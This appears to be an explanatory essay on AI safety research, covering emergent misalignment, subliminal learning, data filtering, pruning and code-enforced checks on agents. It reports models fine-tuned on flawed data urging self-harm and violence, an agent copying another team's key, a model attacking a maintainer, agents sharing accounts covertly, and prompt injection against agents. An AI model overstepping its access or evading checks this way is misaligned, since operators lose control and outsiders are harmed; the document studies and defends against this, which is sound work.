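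In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code can also change its behavior on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and then asked it about other things. Its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the team's paper in January 2026.

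*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the results: the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code. It did not appear in control conditions where the training code was secure, or where the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational. Training a model to write flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, because the context also has to imply that the assistant is doing something wrong.

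*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight fields of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice produced misalignment in every field, while training on correct advice never did. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

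Reinforcement learning that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one field had the same effect. The reward was only a number, so the model could not have copied malice from examples written by someone else. A developer who trains a specialized model with a faulty grader could therefore cause the same problem without any bad text in the training data.

How often it happens varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 questions, leaving out questions from the field of the training data. For each kind they calculated how far fine-tuning moved the model towards the worst possible rate:

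Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved in 10% of its answers before and 55% after, Δ is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Averaged over all datasets and kinds of misconduct, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, between 0.197 and 0.236 for four other models, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain the order. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

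The most extreme results call for some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so part of its shift may be incompetence. Qwen3.8 may have avoided a shift because of the training method. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and in this model the added weights left much of the network unaltered. The researchers also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

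After training on the insecure code itself, the eight open models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight main questions, the original measure, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the Δ scale. A company that checked its new coding assistant with those eight questions would have found nothing wrong.

In his argument about bounded tasks, Drexler assumes that training on a limited task produces limited behaviour. This is reasonable for a network trained only to translate, because bad training examples would mostly produce bad translations. But a narrow change to a general model alters a network that also answers questions about money, health and politics, and the company that made the change has little reason to test those answers.

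Training on correct data did not make models malicious in any of these experiments, so the result does not imply that ordinary specialization does. Wang and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers written by people, and found broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. After the insecure-code training, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

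### Why the effects spread

The OpenAI researchers attribute the spread to characters, or personas, that a model learns from its pretraining text. On this account, training a model on bad advice about cars strengthens a character who would give bad advice on any subject. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which match recognisable concepts. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some of the reasoning models also wrote about having a "bad boy persona".

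Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on 822 varied prompts and measured how far the activity for each prompt was from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning predicts alignment scores afterwards.

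The same content caused about half as much misalignment when Li and colleagues presented it as code instead of advice. Training on medical advice and training on financial advice changed models in similar internal directions (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but medical advice and insecure code produced nearly unrelated changes (−0.04). When the researchers instructed a model to play an evil character, its harmful answers were unrelated to distance.

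These findings count against a universal evil persona, but not against the evidence that a toxic pattern controls misalignment in GPT-4o. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, partly because each explanation rests on different models and data. A company adapting a model can use a prompt's distance from the training data inside the network to decide which questions to test first. But that distance may not match how people divide subjects into fields, so a prompt about money can be close to training data about cars.

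### Building a model that lacks other skills

Since fine-tuning leaves a general model's other skills in place, a developer who wants a model without them could train a small one on a single task from the start or remove parts of a general one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) study both approaches and cite Drexler's 2019 report for the hope that many narrow tools would be easier to control.

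One experiment showed that a narrow skill may be out of reach without broader training. Neural networks received strings of 64 zeros and ones. In each of four basic tasks, a network had to tell whether four particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. In the combined task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those digits. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples, but 27 of 40 learned it when they also trained on the basic tasks, typically within 200 million examples.

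The basic tasks act as a curriculum. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits from 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, which suggests how much harder it is to find the right 16 all at once. A network that can already do the four basic tasks only has to combine four answers. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a library of text. But when skills build on one another this way, a specialist has to train on more tasks than its job requires.

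The next difficulty is removing the extra breadth afterwards. If each skill had its own part of the network, a developer could prune the network by deleting the parts that serve other skills. The researchers trained small networks on two unrelated families of the digit puzzle and pruned them to keep only one. The skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers had deleted as much as they could while preserving the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted one. How much came back depended on the network's random starting point.

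A penalty on the weights worked better. The researchers continued training on the wanted task alone while minimising

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

where L is the error on the task, the θᵢ are weights, and each group g contains all the weights of one unit. Every active unit adds to the total, so training shuts down units that the task does not need. The second term corresponds to λC in the formula for Drexler's argument about cost: it applies deliberately the pressure that he expected economy to supply. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. Drexler's mechanism can therefore work, at least in very small networks and when a developer applies it to one task.

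One study compared ways to make a small language model that predicts Python code. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B and then retraining it on Python files took much less data, for a given size and accuracy, than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger teacher. Pruning also beat distillation in a test on recognising handwritten even digits. But deleting parts of the language model at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting those that seemed least useful for Python, so the model had no obvious separate set of parts for Python.

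The researchers showed how to make a small language model good at one job by pruning, but they did not test whether the pruned models were bad at other jobs. Pruning is cheaper than distillation, so a company that cares mainly about cost would choose it, but it probably also produces a less narrow model. A pruned model starts with everything the general model learned, while a distilled student that sees only Python files starts with none of it.

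Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for building strong narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If a model's intelligence is many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to move the ones they want into a smaller network. If it comes from a single way of thinking, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build at all.

### Knowledge that a model never learned

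A more direct way to keep something out of a model is to leave it out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched every document for a list of technical terms. Their stronger filter removed any document with at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining set. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, and those it classified as harmless went back into the dataset. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

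The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the removed subject, they scored no better than chance when they judged each possible answer without seeing the others. They still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about it, more than ten times as much training as the best methods for finished models withstood. Harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those methods but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

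By the retraining test, this model really lacks something. O'Brien and colleagues do not think 10,000 steps is many in absolute terms, because someone equipped to run 100 can easily run more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The 24,453 documents and accompanying tests they used cost their original makers over $200,000.

The protection has two large gaps. The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt contained it, so access to a web browser could restore much of what the filter removed. Filtering also appears to work for facts but not for tendencies. In other research, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such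 as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. Mythos 5 used programming and persuasion skills to attack the software maintainer, and no filter could remove those skills without removing much of what customers pay for.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a newer method that removes individual tokens from the training data instead of entire documents. This removed the unwanted ability with less harm to the model's other abilities. The advantage of filtering grew with model size, though the experiments did not go beyond about 7 billion parameters. The classifier that selects the tokens still removes whatever is related to a subject, including material that would not contribute to a dangerous ability.

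To avoid the entanglement that made pruning unreliable, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) has the developer choose where a skill will be stored before the model learns it. During training, examples labelled as unwanted can change only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later deletes. Unwanted examples that nobody labelled also mostly changed the reserved weights. Removing biology this way from a model trained on Wikipedia preserved more of its other knowledge than data filtering did for the same degree of removal.

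A company makes all of these decisions before or during pretraining, and they affect every service it builds on the model. It will readily filter out knowledge that almost no customer needs, but it will not remove chemistry or programming from the model behind a thousand products just because one of them, a parcel service, doesn't need that knowledge.

### Services with a common ancestor

The critic who priced the automation of each task at $1 trillion noted that most important AI services will be modified versions of a few base models. A fault in a base model may therefore appear in services throughout the economy. The critic thought this risk was roughly offset because a few developers are easier to control than many.

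Sharing a base model is a serious problem for Drexler's last protection. Suppose two services check the same work and each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each service's misses come from a blind spot in the base model and the rest are independent. About 5.3% of faults then get past both services, including the 5% in the blind spot. A third service built on the same base lowers the total only to about 5.01%.

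Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that related models can also pass traits to each other through data that looks meaningless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers.
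3. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly where teacher and student came from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires nearly the same shift. If the student is a copy of the same model, that direction also represents a love of cats. Another model represents ideas differently, so training it on the numbers passes on less of the preference.

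Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. A preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student had the same system prompt (standing instructions) in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when it was tested without the prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did produce the effect when training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

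Tang and colleagues also varied how closely the teacher and student were related. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student and measured how large the increase was in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
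| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a common base, but a common base makes it far stronger when students learn from the teacher's numbers. In on-policy distillation, which companies now use to merge specialists, however, related models had no consistent advantage, and preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A developer will not find the trait by inspecting the student's text, because the trait comes from the teacher's scores.

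These experiments mostly involve favourite animals in small models, and they concern training, not conversations between finished services. They do not show that two services with the same base would collude. But they do weaken a premise of Drexler's case against collusion, which relied on critics with different histories and objectives. A critic that learned from the outputs or scores of the system it checks may have acquired that system's leanings, even after careful filtering.

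Models built on different bases can still differ in useful ways. The same 13 datasets that badly corrupted Ministral-3-14B left Qwen3.8-27B almost unchanged. If a service built on Ministral and its checker had both learned from this data, a checker built on Qwen would have been much more likely to flag bad output than another copy of Ministral. A buyer can still get the diversity Drexler describes by paying for models from separate developers.

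### Small models

In discussing narrow agents, Bengio and colleagues reply that a service need not be perfectly narrow if it is weak. A small model trained or distilled for one task may keep traces of many other skills, but none good enough to deceive a software maintainer or break into a company.

This is probably right for much of what Drexler had in mind, such as speech recognition and robot control, where small models already do well. Small size limits the harm a model's misconduct can do, but it does not prevent the misconduct. Gemma-3-4B had about the same average shift towards misconduct as the 12-billion-parameter version.

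A small model's general weakness is a less dependable protection than the absence of specific skills. Small models keep improving, so a size that is safe today may not be in two years, and developers would have to keep testing for skills that the service was never meant to have. Many buyers also want a more capable model. A company that needs an agent to repair a large program over several days will not accept a model too weak to find its way around a server, because the job requires that skill.

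## What narrow access and narrow roles restore

A company that needs a capable general model can still limit which tools the model can call, which data it sees, how long it runs and what part it plays in a larger system. These limits don't remove any of the model's skills. But the billing agent could copy another team's key only because someone had given it a command line on the server that held the key, and that access is easy to change.

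### How to set up a domain-specific agent

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones. A general-purpose agent has broadly useful tools, such as a command line or control of the screen, and takes on whatever the user asks. A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. An airline's support agent, for example, can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot open a web page or run code.

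A developer might set up a domain-specific agent as follows:

1. List the tasks and write a separate tool for each action they require. The tool for cancelling a ticket takes a ticket number and does nothing else.
2. Put a check in front of each tool, in ordinary program code that runs whatever the model writes.
3. Fix the form of the output, so that the software accepts a valid tool call or a message to the customer and rejects anything else.
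4. Set limits on steps, time and money. When the agent reaches one, the run stops or a person takes over.

Much of this is standard computer security. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) recommends, among other things, least privilege (a program gets only the permissions it needs) and complete mediation (every action passes through a check). The check should be outside the model. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit order not to, but a correctly written check refuses a forbidden call every time.

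Narrow tools also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. It argues that general-purpose agents built on the language models of the time were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommends limiting an agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks.

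### An airline refund agent

Suppose a customer writes, "The flight to Lisbon was awful. Cancel it and give me my money back." The model interprets the request and calls the cancellation tool. The tool first checks the airline's database, which shows that the customer has already taken the flight, so it rejects the cancellation regardless of the model's reasoning.

Other requests are harder to reduce to a database lookup. The table adapts examples from Hong and colleagues.

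| Rule | Can code enforce it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only the customer's own tickets | Yes | Compare the customer with the ticket's owner |
| Do nothing before the customer logs in | Yes | Block every other tool until the login succeeds |
| Get confirmation before cancelling | Yes | The software asks the customer, instead of relying on the model to ask |
| Offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks | No | "This is the third time" might be a request or just a complaint |
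| State only facts from the customer or the tools | No | Someone has to compare the meaning of the reply with the records |

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce: those about tone, made-up information, following a procedure, and common sense. A company can sometimes substitute a cruder rule that code can enforce, such as blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But under that rule, a customer who politely asks the airline to pay for a hotel would get nothing.

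### How many safety rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely or securely. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety rules. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Five had checkable rules that covered all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for domain-specific agents. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules, which are much harder to write when nobody knows what the agent will have to do.

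The researchers then examined the rules for three domain-specific agents and built checks for the rules that code could enforce. The table shows results with GPT-5, which had the full rules in its prompt whether or not the checks were on.

| Agent | Rules that code can enforce | Runs that broke such a rule without checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline support | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% and 70% |
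| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% and 72% |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% and 67% |

Overall, code could enforce 74% of the rules, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. With the checks on, no run could break a rule they covered, because the software refused any call that would. The agents also remained just as useful, which is the more informative result. The airline agent's improvement could be due to chance, but the other two improvements are statistically clear.

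Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals helped because each came with an explanation, and the agent then tried something else. The same persistence makes an agent look for ways around obstacles. With narrow tools and good checks, most of the ways left are ones the company accepts.

The medical experiment also included a version with two general tools, which let the agent write its own requests to the records system. Replacing them with eight specific tools, before adding any checks, reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 39% to 23%. On tasks designed to provoke violations, the share fell from 78% to 62%. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 59% instead of 64%. This comparison comes closer than any of the incident investigations to testing breadth on its own, because only the tools changed, while the model and tasks stayed the same. However, it covers breaches of office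 rules, not attacks on outsiders.

The figures for medical rules are the least certain. Language models wrote those rules, and the researchers implemented checks for only 23 of the 34 they considered enforceable, partly because some of the others required medical expertise. Real hospital rules might leave more to judgement.

### Agents whose task is not known in advance

A fixed set of rules works for the airline because the airline knows what its agent is for, but a personal assistant might have to do almost anything. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, gives the example of an assistant with a tool for sending money. If the user asks it to refund someone who paid them last week, it needs the tool. If the user asks for a summary of their inbox, any payment is theft. A fixed rule that permits payments leaves the user exposed to theft during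 the summary, and one that forbids them prevents the refund.

Sapien is a policy engine, a program that checks an agent's actions against a set of rules, and it writes new rules for every request:

1. A separate call to a language model reads the user's request and the documentation of the tools. It sees no emails or web pages, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the rules.
2. That model writes a policy stating which tools the agent can call, in what order and with what details.
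3. Ordinary software compares each proposed action with the policy and with what the agent has already done and read.
4. If the software refuses an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can try again.

For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy lets the agent read the invoices and then pay Acme an amount that appears on one of them. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, which would let the agent send any sum to anyone. When a request depends on a document, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy first permits only reading the list, and Sapien writes the rest of the policy afterwards.

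The researchers tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They asked whether the policy would permit any series of actions that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, and a list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. On a set of longer tasks from Toolathlon, Sapien blocked 62.5% to 85%, compared with 22.5% to 35% for the list.

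This protection made the agents only slightly less useful. Agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than unrestricted agents, and their success rate on the full Toolathlon benchmark was within 4% of the unrestricted rate. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy took time.

Most of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. Suppose a user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and an attacker wants the agent to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. Code can check which file the agent writes to, but not whether the summary is faithful to the feedback. Sapien can ask another model a narrow question about this, but under the test's assumptions an attacker could fool that model too.

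Tiffany and colleagues also want to stop agents from improvising harmful workarounds when no attacker is involved. If an employee asked the billing agent to fix the failing test, a policy would probably let it edit the code and run the test but not write to the supplier. Unless the policy model had predicted the lapsed subscription, the policy would also stop the agent from emailing the colleague who could renew it. The researchers acknowledge that tasks that need an unexpected workaround can fail this way. Conversely, a vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces a loose policy that permits many harmful actions.

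The method also depends on narrow tools. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient and the amount, so software can compare them with the policy. A tool that runs any Python program can do almost anything, so the software would have to analyse the program to find out what it does. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers withheld that tool from every agent, including the unrestricted ones, and required Sapien's policies to limit which commands an agent could type. The good results therefore come from agents whose broadest tools the researchers had already removed or restricted.

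### What tools agents have

Developers increasingly install general-purpose tools, which are the hardest kind to check. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. He counted a tool as narrow-purpose if it works in a constrained environment, such as reading data from one service. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, give agents access to an unconstrained environment.

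Of the published tools, 85.7% were narrow-purpose and 14.3% general-purpose, but the general-purpose share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the period. About 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can change things as well as read them. Counts of published tools are a poor measure of how narrow agents are, because an agent with 19 narrow tools and a command line still has general access.

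The classification is only moderately reliable. A language model labelled the tools, and six experts who each checked 100 servers (packages of tools) agreed with it 72% of the time. The agreement score, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.3, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and downloads count installations, not use. The rise of nine percentage points is therefore weak evidence about what agents do at work. The direction of the change is more believable than the exact shares because much of the growth came from tools that control browsers and computers, which are fairly easy to recognise as general.

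Companies can instead give an agent broad tools and limit how long it runs. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This keeps an agent from pursuing a long plan, but the billing agent would need only a step or two to copy the key.

### What dividing the work costs and gains

A developer can also narrow an agent's role, for example by having one agent plan, another carry out the plan and a third review the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Single agents and teams had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

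The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% because its members could look into different sources at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, a team whose members did not communicate lowered success from 56.8% to 17.0%. One agent could look up a recipe and craft the object, but a team with a central coordinator split the same job into needless parts, spent much of its budget on messages, and succeeded 28.2% of the time. On software repair, all the teams did slightly worse than one agent.

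Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, companies will have less reason to divide work among agents for performance as models improve, and those that want the safety benefits will have to pay for them.

Kim and colleagues also measured how mistakes spread by estimating the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Their measure was 17.2 for teams that combined results without checking them and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. The teams' error rate, measured by failed tasks, was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

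Most such systems give different instructions to copies of one model, so they test divided roles rather than specialized models. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that a single agent playing each role in turn did about as well as such teams, at lower cost. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents generally matched or beat five team designs when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that adding a planner and a critic raised the average score by 0.015 and the cost by 79%.

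*ST-Bench* (2026) is an exception. On scientific data analysis, nine of ten team designs beat a single GPT-5 agent, which scored 11.0 out of 100 against 32.0 for the best team. The teams scored higher mainly because they produced usable results more often, and those results were about as good as the single agent's.

Roles can still control who decides. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all using the same model, on competition mathematics problems. Removing the role instructions did not lower the accuracy of first answers. But the reviewer could decide whether to submit an answer to an evaluator, which had the solution and gave a hint after a mistake. The reviewer often held answers back. With one model, forcing the team to submit every time raised the share of initially wrong problems that it went on to solve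 from 19.8% to 61.3%.

The reviewer's caution was no help in mathematics, but it is mildly encouraging for safety that an instruction can make one copy of a model hold back work from other copies. A useful safety reviewer would also have to stop the right things, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that. Yang and colleagues also tried enforcing the roles through strict message formats, much like the fixed output of a domain-specific agent. Between 8% and 17% of runs then failed to finish because they used up their permitted attempts to produce a valid message.

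### Teams of different models

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues for systems that send each request to the most suitable specialist, using independent "judge" models to rate the candidates. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, expect specialists to be easier to test and repair, because each handles a smaller range of requests and repairing one doesn't disturb the others.

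Using different models for different roles can save money. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), choosing each role's model and prompt together reduced the cost per correct answer by 85.2% compared with an alternative method. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (2026) reports that removing the specialists from a pool of agents lowered accuracy on difficult science questions from 62.8% to 57.4% and raised the cost from $0.88 to $2.26.

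But a model presented as a specialist may not be better at its speciality. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on science questions. Even in their own fields, a physics model and a chemistry model did worse than the ordinary Llama model built on the same base. The researchers also combined models into pools, either by choosing one model for each question or by choosing among the models' answers. Larger pools usually did worse than their best member.

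This is less of a problem for Drexler's kind of checking than it seems. A pool has to settle on one answer, so weak members can drag down a strong member, whereas a critic only has to raise an objection that someone then investigates. It matters more whether the critic makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Marjanović and colleagues found that accurate models tended to get the same questions right but were much less alike in their wrong answers. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 models were among the exceptions, making very similar errors although they come from different companies. A buyer who wants diverse critics therefore has to test for diversity rather than infer it from the developers' names.

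### Safety without trust in any part

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that a guarantee of good behaviour from a superintelligent system is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Even with that guarantee, other people could still build or use something dangerous. Without it, safety can come from how a system divides proposing, choosing, carrying out and monitoring plans, even if nobody trusts any of the AI components.

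The essay reprints his 2019 case against collusion and adds that designers should let information pass only through a few chosen channels, because collusion is easier when any component can communicate with any other. Narrow access then limits both what each component can do to the outside world and what it can arrange with the others.

If agents have a browser or a command line, the roles and communication channels in the design only describe what the developer hopes they will do. An agent whose role is "researcher" can use an open browser to buy things, contact strangers or post messages. In the UK AISI test, agents with no direct connection to one another used a public website to share accounts.

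Drexler could reply that giving a researcher an unrestricted browser is a design mistake, and the experiments with rules and policies support him. When developers build narrow tools and check each call, they can rule out many harmful actions without knowing the model's motives. The download figures weaken his view only as a forecast, because they suggest many developers prefer tools that make such designs difficult.

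*Orchestrating Intelligence* warns that modular systems can create new risks when their components are combined in new ways, and that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having few abilities of its own. Checks on each component's tools would not necessarily reveal what the coordinator was using them for.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that dividing work among agents is easiest to justify when they really differ, such as in permissions, models or owners. Copies of one model with different role names do not automatically provide independent evidence. An airline could create real differences by buying its refund agent and its auditor from different developers and letting only the refund agent issue payments.

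### Which protections return

Narrow access partly restores bounded tasks. The airline can limit the refund agent's steps, spending and possible actions, so the agent could not gain computing power or copy itself even if doing so helped with a refund. But these limits don't control how hard the agent tries. If the company rewards it for closing cases quickly, it can still mislead customers into giving up, using only the messages it is allowed to send.

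Narrowing a general-purpose agent's access and role does not remove any of its off-task skills. A refund agent can still write malicious code, and a mistake in its permissions could give it somewhere to run that code. Narrow access is valuable because it makes the skill harder to use, but it protects only while the restrictions hold.

Narrow tools and checks that the agent cannot bypass can fully restore limits on access for a domain-specific agent. Limits on information can be restored only partly, because an airline can hide other passengers' records from its agent but not what the model learned in pretraining. For a general-purpose agent, a policy engine restores some of the limits on access, but an unrestricted browser or command line removes most of them.

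Giving copies of one model different roles can restore a second decision before an action takes effect, but it does not restore diversity. Different models with separate permissions and few channels between them partly restore diversity. How much they restore depends on whether they make different mistakes, which the airline would have to test on its own refund cases.
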